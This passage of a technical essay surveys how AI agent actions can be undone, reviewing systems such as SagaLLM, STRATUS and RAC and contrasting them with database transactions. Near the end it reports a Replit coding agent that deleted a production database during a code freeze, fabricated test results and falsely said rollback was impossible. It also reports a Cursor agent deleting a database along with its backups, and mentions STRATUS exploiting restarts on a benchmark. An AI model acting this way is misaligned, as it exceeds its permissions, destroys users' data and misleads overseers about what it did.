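- If the dependent transactions achieved some condition that undoing T wouldn't break, the compensation must preserve it.

Each company can follow the second rule in its own database, but nobody can enforce it for the whole trip. Anyone who checks after the hotel's refund but before the airline's will find a traveller with a flight and no hotel.

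What a correct compensation includes also depends on policy. When a customer returns goods, the shop may already have ordered replacements from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop must decide whether to reverse those actions too, and whether to give a refund or store credit. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of formal theories of compensation, finds that none has become the accepted standard. A tool described as "undo" could therefore meet any of several definitions, so its developer should say which effects it reverses.

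### What changes when a model chooses the steps

A conventional saga starts to undo its work when a step reports failure. An agent's step can also succeed and be wrong, for example if the agent books a flight for the wrong day. The airline returns a valid confirmation, so nothing triggers the rollback. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, redefine the four ACID properties to cover such errors:

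| Property | Meaning for an agent |
|---|---|
| Semantic atomicity | effects become visible only after the required actions and checks succeed; otherwise the system rolls back or compensates those it can |
| Semantic consistency | the agent may take different steps on different runs, but the outcome must fit the task, its constraints and the evidence |
| Semantic isolation | agents working at the same time, and failed attempts, must not corrupt each other's work |
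| Semantic durability | results, evidence and recovery data outlast the model's conversation |

The researchers built an agent for data analysis on these principles. It divides a task into units, each of which either commits or runs again:

1. The agent examines the data with code that only reads.
2. It writes and runs code for the next part of the analysis.
3. The system checks for errors, asks a language model to review the work, and estimates how far the evidence supports the code. For this estimate, a small model rates how likely the code is with and without the evidence. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may rest on a guess.
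4. If the work passes, the system adds it to the agent's files and memory. If not, it leaves the attempt out of both and tries again, at most twice.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code scored 64.0%, both with the model Qwen3.5. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, the agent scored 77.4% and Claude Code scored 74.2%. The average cost per task rose from $0.08 to $0.10 with Qwen3.5 and from $0.12 to $0.61 with GLM-5.2.

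Much of the gain seems to have come from isolating failed attempts. In one of the benchmark's six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could enter the agent's files and memory. An agent that sees its own rejected result may build on it.

The experiments did not test compensation, such as refunding an airline ticket. The agent worked on files, so the system could undo a failed attempt by leaving out its changes. Sun and colleagues' definition of atomicity also requires reversing only "recoverable" effects, so it does not cover effects that nobody can undo.

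The method would need a further safeguard if it were used for payments, because leaving a failed trip out of the agent's memory risks a second payment, just as restoring a checkpoint does. Sun and colleagues' system keeps a permanent history of tool calls separate from the agent's working memory. A travel agent's host would have to check such a history before every new booking and cancel or reuse any booking left over from the failed attempt.

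## Who supplies the undo steps, and how well do they work in tests?

To undo `book_flight`, a host needs the name of the tool that offsets it, `cancel_flight`, and the booking reference to pass. In a conventional saga, the developer supplies this information for every step. An agent often uses tools from servers that its developer has never examined, so the tool's author or the model may have to supply it instead. There is little research on the subject. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next and found some form of rollback in only 27. Those 27 include three different kinds of rollback, and researchers rarely measure how well any of them works.

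### What each supplier knows

| Supplier | When | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's author | once, when writing the tool | knows what the tool changes and which other tool reverses it | may not bother, and can't speak for other companies' tools |
| The application's developer | when building the agent | knows the task and the company's policies | has to cover every tool, and start again when a tool changes |
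| The model | while planning, or after a failure | can deal with tools that nobody prepared for | may choose the wrong tool, the wrong booking or nothing at all |

A good undo may need information from the tool's developer, the application's developer and the model. Suppose a hotel charges for cancellations within 48 hours of arrival. The developer of the hotel's booking tool knows the rule, and the application's developer knows whether the company would rather pay the fee than keep an unused room. Perhaps only the model has seen the traveller's earlier message saying they want the room even without a car.

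A small pilot favours building the procedure into the tool. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested an agent that configured computer networks through interfaces at several levels of abstraction. The agent was more reliable at the level where engineers had written and checked the procedure for a transaction once, so that it didn't have to work out the procedure on every run. The pilot had 20 runs per level on the basic task and only four under faults. Several interface features also changed together, so the results can't show which one helped.

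### SagaLLM plans the cancellations before booking

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, use models to prepare the compensations before the agent acts. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000:

1. A model drafts several itineraries and revises them until the user chooses one.
2. The system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga of five bookings, each paired with its cancellation.
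3. It records which bookings depend on others. The hotel dates, for example, depend on the flight.
4. It makes the bookings in order, while separate checking agents compare the results with the budget, the dates and the other bookings.
5. If a booking fails, the system follows the recorded dependencies to decide what to cancel, then plans the affected part of the trip again.

The system stores confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the conversation, so a cancellation doesn't depend on the model's memory. Planning the undo steps ahead also lets a person check them before the agent spends any money.

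Chang and Geng's own tests, from March 2025, used scheduling puzzles rather than bookings, so "compensation" meant revising a timetable. In one puzzle, friends have to reach a wedding venue by 3 pm, and at 1 pm an accident triples the travel times to and from the airport. The model DeepSeek R1 then planned for the driver to leave the venue for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already reached the airport at 12:40 under the original schedule. A model that loses track of completed actions like this is also a poor judge of what to cancel. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that a new plan can't alter. But Chang and Geng compare individual schedules and give no success rates, so their tests provide little evidence of how reliably the system would undo a real trip.

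### STRATUS refuses actions that it can't undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, such as a wrong network setting that breaks part of a website. Its developers supply the undo steps, and the repair agent may not take any action that lacks one. Where possible, the tools replace a destructive action with a recoverable one, such as moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it.

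Each repair attempt goes as follows:

1. The system records how bad the fault is. The severity score is a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service commitments and the unhealthy machines.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. For each change, the system puts the earlier state of the affected resource on top of a stack.
3. The system measures the severity again and keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before.
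4. If the score has risen or the service has crashed, an undo agent works down the stack and restores each recorded state, newest first.
5. If the fault remains, the repair agent can try another plan, with at most nine retries.

Chen and colleagues call their undo agent "arguably not intelligent" because it follows the stack mechanically. This makes it predictable, since no model has to decide what to undo during a failure.

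They tested the value of undoing on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud failures, with the model GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undoing solved only one more problem than a single attempt, apparently because each failed repair left the service harder to fix. Undo can therefore help an agent finish its task as well as limit damage. STRATUS's results on a second benchmark are less convincing. It solved half of the 18 problems, but in eight it exploited the fact that restarting part of the system cleared the simulated fault, whereas a restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting that persists.

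Chen and colleagues also prove that the severity never rises above its starting level in any state that the other agents observe. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly, and it does not cover what happens during an attempt. In one of their examples, a faulty software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. The other agents never observe the higher values, but the service's customers would experience them.

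Exact restoration is realistic for STRATUS because Kubernetes, the platform it controls, works from stored descriptions of how each resource should look. STRATUS undoes a change by telling Kubernetes to return to an older description. Airlines offer nothing comparable for tickets, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that outside interactions may need more sophisticated compensation. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, recommends this kind of rollback for agent applications, but found only one study with evidence from their use in production.

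### RAC logs calls and reverses them with fixed code

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC), the system that Perera and colleagues built, wraps the tool calls of an existing agent, so a developer can add it without rewriting the agent. When the car booking fails, RAC does the following:

1. It has already logged every call with its arguments and result. The log now shows the flight and the hotel as completed and the car as failed.
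2. If the error looks temporary, judging by its code or a model's assessment, RAC repeats the car booking and pauses between attempts.
3. If that doesn't work, a model looks for an alternative tool, such as another company's booking tool.
4. If there is no working alternative, RAC rebuilds the sequence of completed calls from the log and reverses it. It cancels the hotel, then the flight.
5. It adds a summary of the failure and the cancellations to the agent's conversation, so that the agent can plan its next step from the true situation.

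A developer can also write a prompt that checks results for semantic errors, so RAC could roll back a confirmed flight booking if it was for the wrong day.

Fixed code controls the order of the rollback, but RAC still has to learn which tool reverses which. It looks in the application's settings and in the tool definitions from the MCP server, and asks a model if it finds nothing in either place. For the tool definitions, Perera and colleagues propose an extra annotation:

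```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "annotations": {"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"}}
```

With this line, the airline's developer could supply the pair once, for every agent that uses the tool. The annotation is the RAC team's own extension, not part of the MCP standard. It can name only a tool on the same server, so it couldn't pair a public post on one service with a correction sent by email through another. It also can't specify a fee, a deadline or the arguments the cancellation needs. A model has to pick the booking reference out of earlier results unless the application's developer has specified where to find it.

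This annotation also creates a security problem because, like MCP's own hints, it comes from the server. A host that follows it automatically gives the server control over which of its tools run after a failure.

RAC's published rollback procedure leaves some actions in place. If the airline books the flight but its reply gets lost, the log marks the call as failed. The rollback covers only completed calls, so it would apparently miss that booking. The procedure also stops and reports an error as soon as a compensation fails. If the hotel refused the cancellation, RAC would stop before cancelling the flight.

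Failures are harder to notice when a tool has no known compensation, because RAC treats such a tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule so that RAC wouldn't raise errors over harmless functions, such as printing text. But suppose an agent books a flight, pays a $200 deposit through a tool with no refund counterpart, and then fails at the next step. RAC would cancel the flight and could report a complete rollback, even though the $200 hadn't been refunded. A host could reduce this risk by warning the user about any tool that has no compensation and lacks MCP's `readOnlyHint`.

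### How RAC performed

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent given instructions and examples for recovering from failures, and SagaLLM. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, RAC relied on the model to find the compensations, so the results mainly concern this third supplier.

The first set of tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telephone company:

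| Tasks | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | not reported | 100% | 99% |

An agent also succeeds in this benchmark if it hands the customer to a human without leaving side effects, so these success rates don't show how often an agent undid something. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed 2% of the runs and RAC completed 99%, yet their success rates were almost the same.

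Three further problems tested recovery more directly, because the agent's instructions didn't mention the failures that would occur. Two of them involved scheduling jobs on machines that broke down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, the agent had to book separate flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. To succeed, it had to cancel the first two. The team repeated these problems with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three:

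| Problem | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

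RAC had the best or joint best result on every problem. But on the group booking, the problem closest to the failed trip, it cleaned up in only two of six runs, both with Gemini. Perera and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 did worse because it hallucinated, but three runs per model are too few to tell whether it really is worse. Gemini's two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. If the two successes had been distributed at random among the six runs, Gemini would have had both one time in five.

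The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain. Perera and colleagues couldn't get the published code to work and received no reply from its developers. They then changed how the system starts its booking phase, rewrote some prompts and repaired errors in the code it generated, so the SagaLLM scores are for a version that the makers of a competing system had modified. RAC's own results are also inconsistent, since for a problem about coordinating a family dinner, the paper reports three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

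The tests don't show which supplier of undo steps is best. In the main results, RAC succeeded in all three runs on seven planning problems, whether the model found the compensations or the team entered them by hand. The team reported no hand-entered version for the group booking, where the difference might have mattered most, and no result isolates the effect of the MCP annotation.

### What happens when nobody supplies an undo

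The problem persists with newer models. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. It left sagas out of the comparison because nobody had registered reversing actions for the tools, so the results show how agents recover without such actions.

In the main test, an action succeeded but its reply got lost. The researchers looked only at runs in which the agent could complete the same workflow when no reply was lost. Agents that simply retried recovered in 21.5% of these runs. A local log of calls, with no undo steps and no way to check the server, raised this only to 21.9%. Recovery reached 97% when every server recognised repeated calls, which prevents duplicate actions but doesn't undo completed ones.

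RAC's log would be of little use without compensations to run. Planarian also relies on them, recording a compensating action for each remote change and replaying these actions on rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian depends on those actions existing and succeeding.

The researchers also interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Plain retries, idempotency keys and the local log never led to a recovery. Checking the server's state before retrying worked in 26% of runs, all of them in one workflow, a cloud deployment. The other three show what was missing:

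- Git, a system for tracking changes to code, had left behind a lock file that blocked further work.
- A half-finished file upload didn't show up in the check, so the agent uploaded the data again.
- A database had created some of its new tables, but its own catalogue didn't match them.

An agent with no permitted way to remove the lock file can't proceed, however well it understands the problem. This strengthens the case for having the tool's author supply the undo steps, because only the author can add a tool that exposes half-finished work and another that cleans it up. Sah and colleagues also list failures during compensation as a category but haven't tested it yet.

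### Undoing too much

Unnecessary cancellations can cost more than the original failure. In Perera and colleagues' tests, SagaLLM ran 137 compensations, or undo steps, on the family dinner problem, although a plain agent solved it while processing about one-fortieth as much text. The compensations changed a simulated schedule, but if each had been a flight cancellation with a $50 fee, they would have cost $6,850.

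This happens because an unexpected event sends SagaLLM back to planning, and the new plan may cancel parts of the old one. Perera and colleagues removed the limits on planning for one of the machine breakdown tests. SagaLLM then ran ten rounds of planning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

RAC compensates only after a failure, but then it reverses everything. If no car is available, it cancels the flight and the hotel even if the traveller would happily take a taxi. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback would rarely help, because RAC has already tried repeating the step and finding an alternative. That may hold for a task that is worthless unless complete, but many trips are still worth something when incomplete. RAC can also repeat work. In the group booking test with Gemini, it made 15 compensations over three runs, although cancelling two flights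 in each run would have taken only six. The agent may have booked the flights again after a rollback.

STRATUS avoids some of this waste by measuring the result of an action before deciding whether to undo it. A travel agent's host could similarly compare the cost of keeping the flight with the cost of cancelling it.

### Whose permission does an undo run under?

A compensation is an ordinary tool call and can do as much damage as the action it offsets. `cancel_flight` cancels a different trip if it is given the wrong reference number, and a refund tool pays out money. RAC's published procedure has no approval step between choosing a compensation and running it.

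A host could at least check compensations that a model proposes. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing failed online services, safety doesn't depend on the model choosing well. The model can propose only seven types of action, and fixed code checks that each proposal stays within its permitted scope and doesn't conflict with other work. If a proposal fails, the code returns the broken rule to the model, which may try again, up to three attempts in all.

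Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, goes further and would treat every compensation as a new action that needs its own authorisation. Agent libOS is a control layer between an agent and its tools, including MCP servers. It lets a call through only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent holds a permission for that particular resource
- the call stays within the limits of the current task
- a fixed policy or a person approves it
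- the agent has enough of its budget left

In Agent libOS, approval by a person can't make up for a missing permission. The system has no compensation function yet, and Zhang writes that a future one would need its own authority and audit record. An investigator could then see who had authorised a booking and who had authorised its cancellation. Agent libOS also records whether a tool's effects can be rolled back, but this record doesn't give the agent permission to reverse them.

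Requiring separate authorisation for undo steps prevents an agent from using "undo" to get around its limits, but it can also leave a task half undone. Suppose a user lets an agent book travel until 6 pm. The agent books a flight, but the car booking fails at 6:05. The agent is no longer allowed to cancel the flight, even though the user would want it to. The same thing could happen when an undo matters most, after the user has withdrawn the agent's permissions because it is misbehaving.

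*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that the original authorisation should include the remedy. In its example, a personal assistant agent pays a holding deposit on an apartment and asks the letting agency's agent to collect the application documents. The agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the process, which protects the user's privacy, but the user loses the deposit and receives only an error message. A person in the same position could have negotiated or accepted the request.

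Bhatia and Neuman object to systems such as SagaLLM, which keep the compensating actions in the plan, because the letting agency's agent was never part of the user's plan. It receives only a capability token, a digital permission that software can pass on to show what it may do. Bhatia and Neuman propose that the token's issuer should write the compensating action into it. They would not leave recovery to the workflow alone, because they argue that a token that lets an agent incur a cost should also let it carry out the remedy.

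Bhatia and Neuman's position paper includes no tests, but it describes several obstacles. Common token formats have no place for a remedy. Programs can often check a token without contacting its issuer, which makes it hard to tell every holder that the task has been cancelled. It is also unclear who would be legally responsible for the remedy if the agency's agent caused the failure but the user's agent had issued the token. No token can recover a forfeited deposit. In that case, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops the process.

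The two positions are compatible. When a user permits a booking, the host could also issue a separate permission to cancel that booking once, valid until the airline's cancellation deadline. It would still work after the booking permission was withdrawn, give no access to other trips and be recorded separately. But the booking has no reference number when the host issues the permission, so the airline's server would have to accept a permission to cancel "whatever this agent booked under that authorisation".

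Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery could make developers careless. If cancelling a hotel is free, a developer may let the agent guess the dates rather than ask the user, even though the hotel still has to hold and release the rooms. They present this effect as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in agent systems. To discourage such carelessness, they propose that every rollback leave a permanent mark on the responsible agent's record, much as airlines record near misses.

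### When another agent has built on the work

Suppose one agent renames a database column from `client` to `customer`, and a second agent then writes a weekly report that reads the `customer` column. If the first agent's task fails and its host restores the old name, the report stops working, even though the first agent's records list the rollback as successful.

Each of the three systems deals with part of this problem. SagaLLM's dependency graph would show that the report relies on the column if both agents belonged to the same planned workflow. RAC reverses dependent actions before the actions they rely on, but it keeps a log for each agent and can't reverse work missing from those logs. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, so no other STRATUS agent can build on a repair before the system has decided whether to keep it. That rule applies only to STRATUS's agents,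 so if a human engineer corrected a setting during a failed repair, the undo agent could overwrite the correction when it restored the recorded state.

Permission is another obstacle when the agents have different owners. If a colleague's agent has booked a taxi to meet the traveller's flight, the traveller's agent can cancel the flight but has no authority over the taxi. It can only make sure the colleague finds out. An MCP subscription could notify the colleague if the airline's server offers one for bookings and the colleague's client is listening at the time.

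## Where does the comparison with databases break down?

A permission to cancel a booking, or a warning that reaches a colleague in time, helps only if a cancellation can still put things right. In a database it can. After a transaction aborts, the data is the same as if the transaction had never run. The hope of getting something similar for agents rests on an analogy: a task made of tool calls resembles a transaction, so a host that keeps similar records and follows similar procedures should be able to undo the task. This reasoning needs four premises, which databases satisfy so routinely that designers seldom have to state them:

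| Premise | Why it holds inside a database | A tool call that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The system controls all the state that the action changes | every change goes to the database's own storage | sending an email |
| Nobody outside relies on the result before the undo | locks hide changes until the transaction commits | publishing a price |
| An inverse exists beforehand | the log keeps the old value as well as the new one | deleting a file that has no backup |
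| The log captures every effect | the database writes the log record before it changes the stored data | posting a password on a public page |

The comparison also assumes that a retry repeats the original request, which isn't true when a restarted agent rewrites the request. Still, preventing duplicates requires less from the outside world than undoing actions does. A cash machine can ignore a repeated command to pay out $100, even though it can't take back the first $100.

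### An email changes storage that the sender doesn't control

When an agent emails a customer, the host can delete its own copy of the message, but the customer's copy is on another company's server. Database researchers noticed this limit early. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted actions into three kinds:

- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undo.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones that the system can and must undo if the transaction aborts.
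- Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wings, are ones that nobody can undo.

Gray illustrates the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who killed the Minotaur and then followed a thread back out of the labyrinth. The thread was a log that let him undo his entry but not the killing.

Compensating for a real action may repair only the records. In *Jim Gray at IBM*, Lindsay suggests a compensation for firing a missile, "debit quantity on hand and send apologies", which corrects the stock count but does not undo the firing.

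Gray's solution was to log real actions and postpone them until the transaction commits. Each action carries a sequence number so that repeating it after a crash has no effect. *Transaction models (Chapter 4. Transaction processing book)* (muratbuffalo, 2024) summarises similar advice from a later textbook by Gray and Andreas Reuter. The system must recognise real actions and run them only when none of the surrounding work will roll back.

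It is difficult for agents to identify irreversible actions and postpone them until the rest of a task is settled. MCP's hints don't identify irreversible tools, and an agent often needs the result of a real action before it can continue. For example, if it has to email a hotel to ask whether dogs are welcome, it can't postpone the email until the trip is final.

Gray had already found that the transaction concept "crumbles" when applied to a travel agency. He proposed keeping a log of compensating transactions, much as a saga does. If all else failed, a compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

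Researchers who study crash recovery have a related problem, which they call output commit. As Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, explain, a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover money from a customer. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which it sent it, whatever fails later. For an agent's email, this would mean:

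1. The host saves the conversation so far, including any tool results that it couldn't obtain again.
2. It saves the model's decision to send the email, with the exact text.
3. It waits until both are in storage that survives a crash.
4. It sends the email.

Saving before sending means the agent doesn't have to decide again after a crash, as with durable execution, though the host may still need an idempotency key to find out whether the email went out. It also helps keep the agent's outside commitments traceable to the internal state that authorised them, which is an aim of Ding and colleagues. However, it delays each output.

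Output commit keeps a system from losing its record of what it sent, but it doesn't help if the message was wrong. Elnozahy and colleagues' survey covers processes that fail by stopping. It leaves out those that keep running and do the wrong thing, such as an agent that emails one customer's invoice to another.

Engineers can restore control of the state only within their own systems. A company that runs its own mail server could delete an unread message from an employee's inbox, but not from a customer's, and it can't make the employee forget a message they have already read.

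### Customers act on a published price

Suppose an agent lists a $1,200 laptop at $120, and 40 customers each order one before the agent corrects the price ten minutes later. The correction restores the old price, but the orders remain. If the shop honours them, it gives up $43,200. If it cancels them, some customers may already have missed another shop's sale.

Databases hide a transaction's changes until it commits. Gray explains that if a second transaction reads the changes before then and the first aborts, the system has to undo the second as well, which is impossible if the second has already committed.

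Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same problem for programs that exchange messages. If the sender returns to a state saved before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back too, or it would hold a message that the sender has no record of sending. The receiver may have sent messages of its own, so the rollback can spread until every program is back at its starting point, which they call the domino effect. Programs can avoid this by coordinating when they save their states, but the people buying the laptop can't be returned to a saved state.

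A system can hide an action's result until someone has checked it, as long as nobody needs the result sooner. A draft contract, for example, can wait for a manager's review. But hiding the result doesn't work for any action meant to make other people act, such as changing a laptop's price, because customers can't respond to a price they can't see.

### A deletion can destroy its own inverse

A database log already contains the information needed to undo a change when someone asks to undo it. But if a tool server deletes a file and keeps no copy, no later calls can restore the contents unless someone else has them.

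Engineers can restore this premise more fully than the others, because making a copy usually takes few resources. But the copy has to be recent and survive the deletion. Some deletions are also meant to be final. If a customer asks a company to erase personal data, keeping a backup that could restore it leaves the request partly unfulfilled.

### A leaked secret has effects that no log records

An agent trying to fix a program might post the program's settings on a public forum and ask for help. Suppose the settings include the password to the customer database. The host logs one call, `create_post`, and the agent can delete the post. But people and programs may have copied the password by then, and neither the host's log nor the forum's will show what they do with it.

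The company can limit the damage by changing the password, which makes the copies useless. It would have no similar remedy if the agent had posted customers' medical records.

Logs can also miss effects inside the company. A host may record that an agent ran a clean-up script but not which 300 files the script removed. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a similar weakness in recovery by replay, which works only if the log includes every unpredictable event that influenced the program. A system that logs incoming messages but not other interruptions can't reliably reproduce what the program did. For the clean-up script, tool servers can supply the missing detail by recording each file they change, but they can't record effects outside the company, such as what a stranger does with a password.

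Engineers can therefore build ways to undo most changes to stored data, and can extend control and logging across one organisation's systems. But they can't make outsiders forget what they have learned or undo what they have done based on a result.

### What "reversible" means in automated planning

Automated planning is the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Its definition of reversibility shows why some fixed undo steps fail even when one system controls everything. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as the set of facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and it adds some facts and deletes others. In plain notation:

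```text
a[s] = (s without the facts a deletes) plus the facts a adds

a is reversible in state s:
    some sequence p of actions gives  p[a[s]] = s

a is uniformly reversible over a set S of states:
    one sequence p gives  p[a[s]] = s
    for every s in S in which a can run
```

An agent might call a tool named `add_member` to give an employee, Ana, access to the finance folder. If she had no access before, `remove_member` restores the earlier state. If she already had access, `add_member` changed nothing, and calling `remove_member` would remove the access she had before. The action is reversible in both cases, but the correct way to undo it depends on whether Ana had access before the call.

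This is a general problem with idempotent actions. Suppose an action changes state s to a different state t, and running it again leaves t unchanged. The system ends in t whether it started in s or t, so a single undo sequence would have to return it to s in the first case and t in the second, which is impossible. Idempotence, which makes a call safe to retry, can therefore make a fixed undo step unsafe.

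RAC's annotation pairs each tool with one compensating tool, which works best for actions that can always be undone the same way. For other actions, the host needs a record of the earlier state, like the old value in a database log.

Developers can also redesign the action to make it reversible. Faber and colleagues use a theorem that an action can be uniformly reversible over all states only if its preconditions cover every fact it affects. `set_price(900)` fails this test because it overwrites any earlier price. A tool that takes both prices, such as `change_price(from=1200, to=900)`, passes if it runs only when the current price is $1,200. `change_price(from=900, to=1200)` then always restores the old price.

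Checking every tool this way would be hard. Even if the undo sequence has to be fairly short, deciding whether an action is uniformly reversible over all states is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The check also requires a complete formal description of what each action changes, which MCP servers don't supply.

### Time and cost change the answer

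An action may have several possible results, some much harder to reverse than others. Planning researchers call an action weakly reversible if each result has at least one possible way back to the original state. They call it strongly reversible if some strategy guarantees a return, assuming that repeated attempts eventually produce every possible result.

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, add a budget to both definitions. In their example, a shopping agent can search for an item, add it to a cart, order it, cancel an order before it ships, or return it afterwards. A return costs 10 units and every other action costs 1:

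| Action to reverse | Result | Cheapest way back | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | the item is in the cart | remove it | 1 |
| Add to cart | the item has become unavailable | search again | 1 |
| Place order | the order has not shipped | cancel, search, add to cart | 3 |
| Place order | the order has shipped | return, search, add to cart | 12 |

Reversing an addition to the cart takes at most 1 unit. Reversing an order takes at least 3 units before shipping and at least 12 afterwards, with no upper limit in either case, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and the agent must then search again. The definition still counts the order as strongly reversible because the agent will eventually succeed.

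The costs are invented to illustrate why a single label on `place_order` would be misleading. The same call becomes harder to reverse once the parcel leaves the warehouse, even though neither the agent nor the tool has changed.

### Who decides whether the restored state is good enough?

In the shopping example, reversing an order means getting the item back into the cart. A customer who only wanted the money back would stop after the cancellation, at a cost of 1 unit. Whether an action is reversible depends on which facts have to return to their earlier values. If those facts include the date and every line of a bank statement, almost nothing is reversible.

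A practical definition therefore requires an acceptably equivalent state. Hoare similarly writes in *Compensable transactions* that a transaction that fails before it completes should restore "an acceptable approximation of" the machine's initial state and of the relevant parts of the real world. But somebody has to decide which approximations are acceptable and which parts of the world are relevant.

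Suppose an agent mistakenly cancels a patient's appointment on Tuesday. Another patient takes the slot before the agent detects the mistake, so it books the next free one, three weeks later. The clinic's manager may see no difference because the patient has one appointment, as before, but the delay matters to the patient, who has been in pain for a month.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give the decision to a curator, a person who rates each tool before the agent runs. Their system looks for a way to reverse each proposed call and scores it from 0 to 1:

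| What the curator records | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | the curator's confidence in the rating, up to 1 |
| The action is reversible while some condition holds | the same, or 0 if the condition no longer holds |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | confidence × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

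If undoing a call takes several steps, the call gets the lowest of their scores. The system blocks any call that scores below 0.80. If a fully confident curator rates the loss from a cancellation fee at 0.1, the booking scores 0.9 and goes ahead, but at a loss of 0.3 it scores 0.7 and is blocked. The same dollar fee could get either rating, and the traveller has no influence over which.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on three kinds of customer service task. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 model-task combinations. On airline tasks, four models improved, but the two that had done best without the system got worse. The benchmark scores task completion, so it doesn't measure how much harm the blocks prevented.

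Other people can at least inspect and challenge a rating made in advance. When the user bears the loss, the user's own standard seems the right one. But a user can't accept a loss on someone else's behalf. If an agent sends a stranger's documents to the wrong address, the user's approval doesn't settle whether the clean-up was enough.

### Four deletions with different outcomes

Deleting a database may cause a minor interruption or a permanent loss, depending on how its owner and the hosting company store backups. In several recent cases, the people affected did not know at first which had happened.

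In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing. The agent had also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, and Vanlightly, who writes about distributed systems, says Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

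According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback covers people's edits and the conversation with the agent as well as the database. Restoring the data could therefore have removed legitimate recent work and part of the evidence of what went wrong.

In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. A single call to the cloud provider Railway also removed the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway had stored them in the same volume, or unit of storage, as the data. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the newest backup still available was three months old.

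PocketOS couldn't undo the deletion with its own tools, and at first understood that Railway couldn't recover the data either. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored it within days, apparently in full. Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

Even recovering all the data didn't undo the incident. Computing reports a 30-hour outage, and restoring a database doesn't bring back the customers a rental company had to turn away during it.

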